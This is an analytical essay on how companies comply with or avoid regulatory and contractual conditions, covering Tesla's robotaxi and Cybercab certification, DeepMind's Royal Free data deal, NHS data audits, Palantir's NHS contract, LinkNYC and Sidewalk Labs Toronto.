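Tesla has a good legal argument. California's Vehicle Code excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot drive a car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Toyota, Ford, BMW and many others sell Level 2 systems, and anyone driving for Uber or Lyft may use one without a special permit. Tesla argues that it would make little sense to restrict a professional driver's use of software that a private motorist can use freely. Lyft also wants these systems kept out of the autonomous-vehicle programme.

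Uber's cars in 2016 also needed monitoring, but Uber was testing them as self-driving vehicles. Tesla sells its software to the public as driver assistance and tells the CPUC that the driver is always responsible. Tesla therefore has a stronger claim to the exclusion than Uber did, although calling the service a "robotaxi" weakens it.

Waymo asked the CPUC to stop companies from describing Level 2 services as "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla (2026) called this unnecessary because state law already bans misleading advertising. Tesla had a point, because the DMV was already using that law against it. By July 2025 the department had accused the company of misleading drivers about its Autopilot software and was seeking to suspend its business for 30 days, as Fuentes and colleagues noted.

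Tesla's case against reporting is weaker. The company has called quarterly reports on Level 2 rides "burdensome", according to Electrek. But it told the CPUC that almost 100% of its rides had used the software at some point, so it already collects at least some of the data.

Tesla also says that cars using its driver assistance crash once every 6.36 million miles, against a US average of once every 702,000. This compares Tesla's customers, on roads where they choose to use the software, with all drivers on all roads. It is weak evidence of how safe the Bay Area taxi service is, which trip data would help to assess.

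The CPUC asked companies about Level 2 rides when it began revising its rules in 2025. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision by one of its commissioners, covers airports, vehicle inspections and other matters, but not Level 2 rides.

### Two routes for cars without a steering wheel

Companies can also choose between routes at the federal level. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The US government does not approve designs before the cars go on sale, but NHTSA can check them afterwards. Many of these standards were written for cars with a human driver. One requires a foot control for the brakes, which is a problem for a robotaxi without pedals.

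A manufacturer can ask NHTSA to exempt a car from the standards it does not meet, or certify that the car meets every applicable standard. Zoox has an exemption for its robotaxi, while Tesla certified its two-seat Cybercab. Neither vehicle has a steering wheel or pedals.

| | Zoox's exemption | Tesla's self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| Company's position | The car needs an exemption from some standards | The car meets every standard that applies |
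| NHTSA's approval before launch | Required | Not required |
| Limit on numbers | 2,500 vehicles a year | None |
| Duration | Two years | No fixed end |
| Status | Granted in July 2026 | Under audit since September 2026 |

In 2022, Zoox certified its own vehicle, as Tesla is doing now, and NHTSA opened an investigation. After a standoff of about two years, Zoox said it would seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*. It also agreed to stop saying its vehicles met the federal standards, Gear Live (2026) reported. The exemption lets Zoox charge for rides, but the cap could limit it if demand grows. At Tesla, Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs.

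The exemption is less demanding than it may appear, because it does not test how well the software drives. NHTSA stated in its Zoox ruling that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from the driving system when deciding on an exemption. *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (Axios) explains that the agency looks at narrower questions, such as whether the car can stop as quickly as one with a brake pedal. Tesla avoided an application and a production cap by certifying the Cybercab itself, but there is no federal driving test for it to avoid.

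### The Cybercab audit

Tesla began commercial Cybercab rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the data behind Tesla's certification and how far Tesla relied on treating some safety standards as inapplicable.

A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a legal order with 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. Failing to answer fully and truthfully could cost the company up to $139 million, according to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*. Among other things, the agency asked how the car met the foot-brake rule and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify it.

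The answers were due on 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla's public response was a single sentence marking the entire file as confidential business information, as Rivers reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge the answers, though NHTSA can read them in full.

NHTSA had announced no finding from the audit when Rivers reported on 6 November. The agency could accept Tesla's explanation and close the case. If it rejects the certification, Tesla could face a recall or civil penalties.

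Tesla's full defence is not public because its answers are secret, but Lambert expects the company to argue that rules for human drivers were never meant to cover a car that drives itself entirely. This is a reasonable argument about the purpose of some rules, since a mirror that helps a driver see behind the car is of no use without one. NHTSA also wants to remove such obstacles to driverless cars, and has begun work on eight changes to its standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors.

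The wording of the current rules is a bigger problem for Tesla, because a rule that requires a foot control is hard to read as allowing a car without one. NHTSA would also have less need to rewrite the standards if they already exempted driverless cars, and it says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes that work. Tesla may have certified the car too early, even if it is right about what the law should be.

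### Lawful choice and evasion

A company can lawfully choose the lighter of two rules open to it, as Uber did when it tested in Arizona. It evades a rule when it acts as though the rule does not apply to it, but the rule does. The DMV considered Uber's week of operating in San Francisco evasion, although Uber openly argued that the rule did not apply and no court ruled on the matter. Either way, the San Francisco launch does not count as a breach of a permit condition, because Uber had no permit.

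According to the regulator, Tesla's Bay Area service is lawful as long as its drivers actually supervise the software. If they stopped, the service would start to look like an autonomous one operating without the right permit. The CPUC would struggle to notice because it does not collect the trip data.

The Cybercab case is still open. Federal law forbids manufacturers from certifying a car if they have reason to know the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect. If NHTSA rejects Tesla's reading of the rules, the strength of its legal argument will help show whether Tesla made an honest mistake or evaded them.

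Regulators can make conditions harder to avoid by basing them on what a company does rather than how it describes what it does. For example, California could require basic reports from any company that carries paying passengers in its own fleet while its own software does much of the driving. This would cover Tesla without burdening every Uber driver who uses lane-keeping assistance. Requiring reports would also be easier to justify than requiring a full autonomous-vehicle permit, since Tesla's cars have drivers.

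Avoidance also distorts the record of compliance. Uber and Tesla have both held California testing permits, and the DMV has not suspended or revoked either permit, so both help make the industry look compliant in a count of permit-holders. But the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's cars before the company had a permit, and Uber's fatal crash happened in Arizona. Tesla logged no test miles in California for six years, according to The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026), so it had little opportunity to break its testing permit's conditions.

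A compliance rate among permit-holders leaves out what companies do under other rules. In California, the omitted activity is probably still small. Tesla took more than three months to provide its 40,000 rides, while Waymo provides over half a million a week across all its cities. The omission would matter more if other companies followed Tesla in operating under other rules, because the compliance rate could stay high while covering a shrinking share of the industry.

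## Health-data partnerships and limits on use

A company that wants medical records cannot easily avoid a hospital's conditions, because it would struggle to get the same records elsewhere, whereas Uber could move its cars to Arizona. But the hospital has difficulty checking whether the company keeps the conditions it accepts.

### The terms of a data-sharing agreement

An organisation that wants patient data from NHS England, which oversees England's National Health Service, must sign a general contract and a separate agreement for the data it will receive. According to NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits*, these documents state how the organisation may use the data, where it may store them, who may see them and what benefits should result.

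Health-data agreements usually contain five kinds of limit. Suppose a hospital gives a firm the records of 10,000 kidney patients to test a warning system.

| Limit | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the firm may do with the records | Test the warning system and nothing else |
| Access | Who may see them, and where | Twelve named engineers, all in the UK |
| Linkage | Combining them with other data | No matching with location or shopping data |
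| Retention | How long the firm may keep them | Delete every copy within 30 days of the test |
| Onward transfer | Passing them to others | Nothing to a parent company or subcontractor without written consent |

The purpose limit matters most, because the hospital needs a clear purpose to work out how many records the firm needs and for how long. If the agreement gives the purpose as "improving care", almost any use will fit. Limits on linking the records to other data matter even when the hospital has removed patients' names, since a date of birth and a few dates of treatment can be enough to identify someone.

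Data-protection law in Britain divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. In these partnerships the hospital is usually the controller and the firm the processor. Until 2018 only controllers had duties under this law, but processors now have some too. A processor that uses records for its own purposes becomes legally responsible as a controller.

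Misuse leaves few outward signs because copying a record does not change the original. If a firm used a patient's records to develop an unrelated product, the patient would notice nothing. The firm could later delete the records and keep what it had learned from them. The best evidence is usually a log of who opened which records and when, but the firm itself often keeps that log.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

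DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, built an app called Streams with the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs several London hospitals. Streams checked test results for signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill, and alerted a nurse or doctor when a patient was in danger.

The Royal Free signed an agreement in September 2015, and DeepMind began processing about 1.6 million patient records that November to test whether the app was safe. The records identified people who had attended the trust's hospitals over the previous five years, most of whom had no kidney injury. When DeepMind announced the project in February 2016, it did not say how many records it had received or that they identified patients. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, investigated in response to complaints from the public.

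The trust argued that it had patients' implied consent. On that basis, the NHS routinely assumes that a patient who sees a doctor accepts that the nurses and laboratory staff involved will see the relevant records. Implied consent covers only "direct care", meaning the care of that patient, and the trust said that testing Streams qualified.

The ICO announced in *Royal Free* (2017) that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* summarises the ICO's reasoning. A patient who had visited the emergency department in the past five years would not have expected an outside company to use their records to test an app. The trust had not told patients enough for them to object, and had not shown that it needed to share 1.6 million records. It had also started the project without a privacy impact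 assessment, a study of the risks to the people whose data would be used.

### Why DeepMind was not at fault

The ICO held the Royal Free responsible because the trust was the data controller. According to ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*, a review panel that DeepMind had appointed found no evidence that the company had violated its data-sharing agreement, and likewise said any legal problems with the testing were matters for the trust.

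The case therefore adds no breach to DeepMind's record. That is only weak evidence of good conduct, because the 2015 agreement required so little of the company that complying was easy. The ICO found that the agreement did not do enough to keep the data to a minimum or to restrict their use to a limited purpose.

DeepMind accepted part of this criticism. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote for the company in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* that the agreement "could have been much more detailed" about the project and the rules for handling data. They also said that DeepMind had been wrong not to publicise the work at the start. In 2016, before the ICO ruled, the company and the trust had renegotiated the agreement and replaced it with a much fuller contract that tightened the conditions. DeepMind published the new contract.

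### The undertaking and the audit

The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000. Instead it asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise that is not itself one of the regulator's statutory powers. The trust had to:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trials;
- explain how it would respect patients' confidentiality in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment;
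- commission an audit and give the ICO the results, which the regulator could publish.

The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit, which Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust published in 2018. According to the trust, the audit concluded that the use of Streams was lawful and that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app. The auditors also noted that Streams did not use AI. It followed a simple decision tree that was already standard across the NHS.

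Linklaters also concluded that the earlier testing had been lawful, as long as it was necessary to use confidential records. This was hard to reconcile with the ICO's finding. Computer Weekly reported that a deputy commissioner said the ICO could not "endorse a report from a third-party audit".

Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, objected more strongly. The auditors, Linklaters, had judged confidentiality by whether the disclosure would trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience. In a letter to the ICO, she argued that the test should be what a patient would reasonably expect (National Data Guardian, 2018). Linklaters had relied heavily on a case from 2000 about anonymised data, decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. Caldicott also said that safety testing was not direct care, because staff could not yet rely on the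 app to treat anyone.

Caldicott had the better argument about testing. If a plan to help patients one day were enough to make a project direct care, hospitals could use implied consent for almost any medical software. But Caldicott acknowledged that only the courts could rule on the law of confidence. The letter did not dispute the finding about how DeepMind had used the data, and the audit is the best available evidence that the company kept to its purpose limit, though the trust that commissioned the audit had an interest in a good result.

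In July 2019 the ICO accepted that the trust had done everything the undertaking required. The ICO had no outstanding concerns about how Streams was then using personal data.

### The promise to keep the data away from Google

DeepMind had tried to reassure patients who worried about its parent company. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, said the company operated autonomously and that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018). Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* reported that a spokeswoman repeated the assurance in July 2017 and added that the data would never be "commercialised in any way". DeepMind's reviewers found that, as far as they could tell, the company did not share its data with Google.

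In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. DeepMind's *Scaling Streams with Google* promised that patient data would stay under the hospitals' "strict control". The company also said it would keep the data strictly separate from Google's other projects. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* said DeepMind seemed to be weakening its commitment.

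The transfer finished in September 2019. DeepMind (2019) said it had given its partners time to ask questions and to choose whether to continue. Five of the six NHS trusts working with the company moved to new contracts. The sixth, Yeovil District Hospital, declined because it had found that it did not need Streams.

Whether DeepMind broke its promise depends on what "linked" means. Many patients probably feared that Google would combine their medical records with their searches or use the records to sell advertising. No public evidence shows that Google did either, so if "linked" refers to those uses, DeepMind kept its promise.

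But Suleyman's wording was broader. Once the Streams team had moved, Streams was a Google service and a Google company was processing the records, so it is hard to argue that the data were not "associated" with any Google service. The claim that DeepMind's health work was autonomous from Google was also no longer true. On the plain meaning of the words, DeepMind did not keep its promise.

The transfer was still not a breach, because the assurance was a public pledge and no regulator or court found that the transfer violated a condition. The hospitals agreed to the new contracts, so the change was a renegotiation. The patients, whom DeepMind had been trying to reassure, were not parties to the contracts and had no say in the transfer.

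The separation between DeepMind and Google was weak from the start. The Royal Free signed its 2015 agreement with Google UK Limited, and DeepMind already belonged to the same corporate group. The hospitals could have made the promise of separation binding with a clause that barred any transfer to another Google company, or required the data to be deleted if the team moved. That would have protected patients if the group restructured, which DeepMind's managers could not rule out.

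DeepMind had said that Streams would become an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere. The product fell short of that goal, and Google, its new owner, did not keep it for long, deciding in 2021 to shut it down.

### The patients' lawsuit

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He sought damages for misuse of private information (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024, *Prismall v Google*). The claim covered the first transfer in October 2015 and the live feed of data that continued until September 2017.

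The High Court threw out the case in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal in December 2024. The case failed because of the form of the lawsuit, without a full trial on how the companies had used the records. English law lets one person sue for a large group without asking its members, but only if they all have the "same interest" in the claim.

One patient's record might describe an HIV diagnosis and another's a single visit for a sprained wrist. To give everyone the same claim, Prismall's lawyers had to leave out individual circumstances and rely on what all 1.6 million patients had in common, so the claim was only as strong as the weakest one in the group. According to Claims Journal (2024), the High Court saw no prospect of showing that every patient had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, or that the companies had misused it in every case.

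Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, quotes the Court of Appeal's view that such claims will always be "very difficult to bring". 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) says the ruling probably ends them. A patient with a sensitive record could still sue alone, but the case would often cost more than any damages. So in practice, patients depend on the hospital and the regulator to enforce limits on the use of their records.

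### Google and Ascension

A similar deal in the United States caused just as much alarm but led to no comparable finding. In November 2019 the Wall Street Journal revealed that Ascension, one of the country's largest hospital chains, was sharing identifiable records of millions of patients with Google without having told the patients or their doctors. In the work, which the companies called Project Nightingale, Google was moving Ascension's data to its cloud and building tools to help doctors search records and plan treatment.

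Within days, the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the federal health-privacy law HIPAA, opened an inquiry. Google and Ascension replied that their contract complied with HIPAA and that Google could not combine the records with its consumer data or use them for advertising. The office has not publicly announced a violation by either company, so the case does not establish a breach, though that does not prove Google kept every condition.

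HIPAA lets a hospital share identifiable records with a contractor, known as a "business associate", without asking or telling patients. The contractor must sign an agreement that limits what it does with the records, and the work must serve a purpose the law permits, such as treatment or running the hospital. Google and Ascension had such an agreement.

The Royal Free also shared identifiable records with a Google company without telling patients. The ICO asked whether those patients would have expected this, whereas HIPAA mainly required Ascension to have a permitted purpose and a suitable contract. Patients may therefore be just as surprised by a use that the law allows, so public anger is a poor guide to whether a company broke a condition.

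### Audits of NHS data

NHS England audits organisations that receive its data, including companies, universities, charities and other parts of the health service. These audits are a better test of routine compliance than the DeepMind and Ascension cases, because most recipients of health data do not make headlines.

Auditors compare what an organisation does with what it agreed to do. They record a breach, called an "agreement nonconformity", if the organisation has failed to meet a requirement of its contract or data-sharing agreement. They record an "organisation nonconformity" if it has broken only its own internal rules, and an "observation" if it has not broken a rule but might. They then agree a plan to fix the problems, and may return to check on it.

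In 2022 the BMJ, a medical journal, investigated seven years of these audits. NHS Digital, which then ran them, had audited 33 organisations in the previous 12 months, and all had breached their agreements, according to a summary by the security company Digital Guardian. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline had broken its agreement in ten ways. Auditors rated it high risk in December 2021 but later changed the rating to low.

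The 100% breach rate is weak evidence of how many patients were in danger. An organisation commits a breach if it stores data in a secure building that its agreement does not name, even if the building meets the same standards. NHS England also warns that a nonconformity does not necessarily mean anyone broke data-protection law or put privacy at risk. It is unclear how NHS Digital chose the 33. If it picked those it considered risky, the rate among all recipients would be lower.

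Newer audits have found similar problems, although NHS England's reports do not give an overall rate. In 2026 auditors found that a University of Oxford department that studies population health had not complied with its agreement in five respects. It had processed data outside the UK, which its agreement did not allow, without telling NHS England. The department fixed this during the audit.

In a 2025 audit of IQVIA, a company that analyses health data, NHS England could not fully check how people had used the company's software tools because records of activity before June 2025 were not available. IQVIA may have followed every rule during that time, but the auditors could not confirm it. Agreements should treat a missing log as one of the more serious breaches, because auditors cannot rule out serious misuse without the records.

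Organisations report few problems themselves. According to *NHS* (Merron, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, they notified NHS England of no data breaches between March and December 2023, three in 2024, five in 2025 and two in the first months of 2026. Audit findings are not directly comparable because they include many lesser failures. But auditors regularly find broken conditions, which suggests that NHS England would learn of far fewer if it relied on organisations to report them.

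Audits miss things too. According to the report on an audit of Cambridge's university hospitals and the University of Cambridge, auditors saw only a sample of activities and, because interviews were by video, could not witness some controls that they would normally check in person. NHS England therefore cannot treat a clean audit as proof of full compliance.

The penalties are light. NHS England can suspend access, order an organisation to destroy the data or report it to the ICO, but none of the organisations in the BMJ's investigation lost access. The campaign group medConfidential says that no audited recipient has ever received a lasting sanction. It cites Harvey Walsh, a health-data company that had already broken its contract in 2016 when a second audit found at least four apparent breaches of data-protection law.

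NHS England says it must weigh any penalty against the possible harm to patient care. This is a fair concern if a hospital needs the data to plan treatment, or if a suspension would halt a medical study. The concern is much weaker for a company that sells analysis and has broken its contract before. NHS England could suspend new data deliveries to such a company while letting it finish urgent work, which would do little harm to patients.

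Sometimes outsiders discover a failure before the auditors do. UK Biobank, a charity, holds health data on half a million volunteers and shares them with researchers. In 2026 the Guardian found that NHS hospital data had appeared on the open internet several times, according to medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*. Biobank data later turned up for sale on e-commerce sites. UK Biobank said that the hospital records were not personal data, but the newspaper identified individuals from them. Journalists could find these leaks because the data were public, but they could not have found the same records on a researcher's private server.

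### Palantir's NHS contract

Palantir, an American data-analytics company known for its work with armies and intelligence agencies, began working for the NHS in March 2020, helping to build a store of pandemic data for £1. In 2023 NHS England chose the company to run the Federated Data Platform, which connects information from hospitals across England to help staff with tasks such as managing waiting lists and planning operations. The deal is worth up to £330 million over seven years, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026).

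The contract makes Palantir a data processor, which may use the data only on instructions from the controllers, NHS England and the local trusts. Palantir may not sell the data or use them for its own purposes. When NHS England first published the contract, it blacked out much of the text, which made it hard for outsiders to judge how well these limits would work.

Critics have raised several objections:

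- **Dependence:** the NHS could become locked into one supplier. MPs called the country's reliance on Palantir a weakness, Constantin (2026), in *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*, reported.
- **Value:** some MPs and doctors doubt that the platform works well enough to justify its cost, according to Marsden (2026), in *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*.
- **Trust:** campaigners object to the political views of Palantir's founders. Colbert and Chowdhury (2026), in *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir*, point to co-founder Peter Thiel's hostility to the health service.

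None of these objections amounts to a breach. The concern about value could become a shortfall if the platform does not deliver what NHS England expected. The others concern whether the government should have chosen Palantir, and would remain even if the company kept every condition. On the public record, no regulator, court or auditor has found that Palantir misused NHS data. As with any data processor, the absence of such a finding is reassuring only if someone independent regularly checks the access logs.

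NHS England responds to privacy concerns mainly by saying that the health service controls the data and decides who can see them. Palantir likewise says that it supplies software and does not collect or sell its customers' data. Both statements describe the contract accurately, but they do not show how people use the platform.

The government could have ended the contract without proving that Palantir had done anything wrong. The contract has a break clause at the end of its first term in early 2027, and ministers began a full review in June 2026, according to Reuters' *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). Two parliamentary committees had called for the contract to end. In November the health minister James Frith told MPs that it would continue until 2029, and called the extension "a bridge, not the destination".

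Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and said it would invest more in Britain. The legal campaign group Foxglove was less positive. Writing for the group, Hegarty (2026) said in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have ended the deal but chose to continue it for two more years.

Frith said the NHS must avoid being locked into a single technology. The search for a new supplier will start in the second half of 2027 and should take about 18 months, so the NHS could not have replaced Palantir by early 2027 without starting much sooner. A break clause gives a public body little power over a supplier if the body has no replacement ready.

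The government may have to set conditions for the next contract before it has the full results of an independent review of the platform. Imperial College London is leading the review, and its final report is not due until 2029, by which time the government expects to be finishing its choice of supplier. The reviewers could help by publishing interim findings on access and data use before the tender opens in 2027.

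## Smart-city projects and promised public benefits

NHS England kept Palantir partly because it had no replacement ready. Cities face the same difficulty when a technology firm falls behind on something it promised to build for the public. Cancelling the contract may take away the part that residents already use.

### Conditions of delivery

A smart-city project uses sensors, wireless networks and software to run urban services. A firm that takes on such a project often accepts conditions about what it must deliver, such as installing equipment, sharing its revenue, covering poorer districts or supplying the city with data.

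Firms break these conditions more gradually than they break prohibitions. If a contract forbids a firm to sell records, a single sale breaks it. But a firm that must install 1,000 charging points in five years can be 100 behind schedule after the first year and still catch up. It will usually have an explanation, such as slow permits or a weak market, which may be partly true.

Anyone can count charging points, so a failure to deliver them is much easier to see than the misuse of a medical record. Deciding when to act is harder, because a city that cancels early may lose a project that could have recovered, while waiting makes it more dependent on the firm. The easiest option is often to change the target.

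### LinkNYC's contract

In December 2014 New York City hired CityBridge, a consortium of technology and advertising companies, to replace its payphones. The new LinkNYC kiosks would offer free Wi-Fi, phone calls and charging. Advertising on their screens would cover the cost and earn money for the city.

New York City's technology department, DoITT, supervised the deal. Its *Franchise Agreement for the Installation, Operation, and Maintenance of Public Communications Structures* entitled the city to half of CityBridge's gross revenue or a guaranteed minimum, whichever was greater. The minimum rose from $20 million in the first year to $70.9 million in the fifteenth, for a total of $750 million.

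NYC DoITT's *Public Communications Structure Franchise Agreement Attachment SRV (Services)* required CityBridge to install 7,500 kiosks within eight years, with annual targets for each borough.

On paper, the city was well protected. CityBridge had to provide a $75 million performance bond for the installation work, money it would forfeit if it broke a stated condition. It also had to provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on demand, for $20 million at first and $25 million later. If CityBridge missed a payment, the city could collect from the bank five business days after demanding the money. Officials could also inspect the company's records, including confidential ones.

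The penalty for delay was much weaker. The contract capped the agreed damages for missed service standards at $1 million a year from the third year. While those damages applied to a delay, the city had no other remedy. By the fifth year, the cap was only about 2% of the guaranteed payment, which gave a company short of cash little reason to keep building.

The schedule also put the most profitable kiosks first. Manhattan was to receive 63% of the kiosks due in the first three years. The contract included 1,500 kiosks without advertising, all outside Manhattan. Only 80 of these were due by the end of the third year, so the other boroughs would lose the most if the project stalled early.

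### What New York received

The project stalled in 2018. Smart Cities Dive counted 1,769 active kiosks in March 2020, well short of the 2,830 the original contract required within three years.

CityBridge had also largely stopped paying the city. DoITT's commissioner, Jessica Tisch, told the city council that the company had paid $2.6 million of the $32.3 million it owed for the 2019 fiscal year. It had paid none of the $43.7 million due for 2020, despite collecting $105 million from advertising. Tisch called these "multiple breaches of contract".

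The state comptroller's audit, published in July 2021, confirmed much of this. The New York State Comptroller's *LinkNYC Program Revenues and Monitoring* (2023), a follow-up to that audit, reports that the city had failed to collect almost $70 million. CityBridge had missed its targets for installing kiosks and spreading them across the boroughs, and had switched some on late. DoITT had not always charged damages for the late ones. Based on the auditors' findings, the missing kiosks and payments were breaches of the agreement as well as shortfalls.

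The Bronx had only 137 of the 1,869 kiosks in the audit. Samuelian (2026), in *Let's Be Honest. LinkNYC Has Been a Failure*, blames the city for never enforcing its rules on fair distribution, but the rules themselves also favoured Manhattan. The original schedule gave the Bronx 164 of the first 2,830 kiosks, an even smaller share than it had in the audit, and the city let CityBridge fall short of that number. The finished network would have given the Bronx about 10% of the kiosks, although about a sixth of New Yorkers live there.

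CityBridge said that installation was harder and more expensive than expected, "largely due to the City's own rules and bureaucracy". The contract let the guaranteed payment fall in proportion if delays by the city kept the number of advertising kiosks below 4,000. CityBridge's complaint could have justified a smaller payment, but hardly paying nothing for 2020.

Many of the kiosks that CityBridge did install were in poor condition. Auditors found problems with cleanliness or operation at 76% of the 227 sites they checked, according to *LinkNYC’s Woes Continue* (Haynes, 2021). That figure includes dirty screens as well as broken phones, so it overstates how many kiosks were out of use. *NYC’s IT chief slams stalled public Wi-Fi project* (Route Fifty, 2020) reported that the city had fined CityBridge $142,000 over two fiscal years for broken or unmaintained phones.

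The privacy conditions were harder to check, because a passer-by could see that a kiosk was missing but not what an existing one recorded. Samuelian reports that an audit commissioned by the city found that CityBridge had not properly anonymised MAC addresses, the codes that identify individual phones and laptops. In December 2022, the city asked the company how it had fixed the privacy problems identified in the audit. Neither the city nor KPMG, the auditor, had verified the answers when the city released the audit, according to NYC OTI's *Cover Letter to Release of Privacy Audit*.

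### Two rounds of renegotiation

The city first relaxed the contract in 2018, before the worst of the missed payments. In the first two years it had collected slightly less than $43.4 million, just above the guaranteed $42.5 million. Even so, it planned to let CityBridge defer some payments at 10% interest, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *NYC wants to revise Wi-Fi kiosk deal based on financial returns* (2018).

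The 2018 amendment also gave CityBridge ten years to finish the network instead of eight. It cut the number of kiosks due by the end of the third phase from 2,830 to 1,653, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Final Letter Report on the Installation of LinkNYC Kiosks* (2020). Because of the lower target, any later check of that phase would leave out more than 1,100 missing kiosks.

The relief did not save the business. NYC DoITT acknowledged in its *Link5G Design Proposal* (2021) that the financial model had failed and that LinkNYC had faced bankruptcy by 2019. In 2021 the city agreed to a second amendment, under which CityBridge would also build 32-foot towers, called Link5G, and rent space in them to mobile-phone companies. Sandoval and McWhirter set out the new payments and deadline in *Tall Order*.

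| | 2014 contract | 2021 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Kiosks required | 7,500 in eight years | 4,000 by 2026 |
| City's share of revenue | 50%, later 55% for advertising | 8% up to $200 million, 50% above that |
| Guaranteed payments | $750 million over 15 years | $87.5 million from 2021 to 2030, including $60 million of old debt |
| Location | 48% outside Manhattan | 90% of new kiosks outside Manhattan or above 96th Street |

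Excluding the old debt, the new guarantee comes to about $27.5 million over ten years, less than the original contract promised for its fifth year alone.

The city had reasons to accept. CityBridge paid $25 million of its debt in June 2021, and the city might have recovered less if the company had gone bankrupt. DoITT also warned that the kiosks could stop working, which would have cut off free emergency calls. But DoITT presented this case jointly with CityBridge and its new investor, ZenFi. Officials who argue a case alongside a company are poorly placed to press it for money, which is the risk Allen saw in sandboxes.

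One change clearly improved the contract by requiring CityBridge to put at least 739 kiosks in 13 districts that the city chose partly for their low incomes and poor internet access. CityBridge could no longer meet most of its target in the richest parts of Manhattan.

The new business also started slowly. Only two of nearly 200 Link5G towers had 5G equipment in about mid-2024, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's massive Link5G towers aren't actually providing 5G (yet)*. In April 2025 a city official testified that the whole network had about 2,200 kiosks, including the towers (citymeetings.nyc, *LinkNYC kiosks and public WiFi infrastructure*, 2025). CityBridge still had to build about 1,800 more by 2026. The city had also been slow to change its own oversight, and by 2023 it had fully carried out only seven of the state comptroller's 18 recommendations.

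New York's 2014 contract let CityBridge show advertisements on a new kiosk immediately, even before the city had inspected it. The city could instead have tied the profitable part of the deal to the unprofitable part by releasing advertising rights in Manhattan in batches, each of which depended on working kiosks in the other boroughs. CityBridge would then have lost income as soon as it fell behind, and officials would not have had to choose between small fines and cancelling the whole project.

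### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

Toronto bargained harder before anything was built. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency that redevelops the city's shoreline, chose Sidewalk Labs to help plan Quayside, a 12-acre site. Sidewalk Labs was owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and had helped create CityBridge's advertising business. It wanted to build a district with sensors, new kinds of infrastructure and timber buildings.

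Waterfront Toronto and Sidewalk Labs signed an agreement in July 2018 to develop a plan together. Sidewalk Labs published its draft in June 2019, and it went well beyond what Waterfront Toronto had expected. Waterfront Toronto listed "threshold issues" and said the agreement would end on 31 October unless they were resolved. The table draws on Waterfront Toronto's *Overview of Realignment of MIDP Threshold Issue Resolution*.

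| Issue | What Sidewalk Labs proposed | What it accepted in October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 190 acres | 12 acres, with any expansion needing further approval |
| Development | Sidewalk Labs as lead developer | A public competition to choose its development partners |
| Public transport | A public commitment to fund a light-rail extension | The agency's support, but no commitment |
| Data | A new "Urban Data Trust" | Existing law, with the agency in charge of data governance |
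| Patents | A promise not to enforce its Canadian digital patents | Canadian innovators could use its foreign ones too |

The data rules were the most controversial. Sidewalk Labs had proposed that an independent trust oversee "urban data", its name for information collected in the city's physical spaces. This new category could have made it unclear which privacy laws applied. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, resigned as an adviser in 2018 because the company would not guarantee that everyone collecting data would remove identifying details at the source.

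In a 2019 letter to Sidewalk Labs, *Plan Development Agreement Threshold Issues*, Waterfront Toronto recorded that the company would drop the trust and the term "urban data". Sidewalk Labs would store and process personal information in Canada, but it promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" to do the same with other data, which would have been much harder to enforce. It also agreed not to lobby governments about privacy rules for the project without Waterfront Toronto's consent.

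The letter did not approve the project. The agency still had to evaluate the plan and consult the public, and it reserved the right to ask for more changes. Its board was due to decide by 31 March 2020 but postponed the vote.

Sidewalk Labs withdrew on 7 May 2020, before the board had voted. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic and said the company could not make the 12-acre project financially viable without giving up core parts of the plan. Many critics credited public opposition instead. The two explanations are compatible because the agency's limit on the area left fewer buildings to fund expensive infrastructure, and the pandemic then made property a riskier investment.

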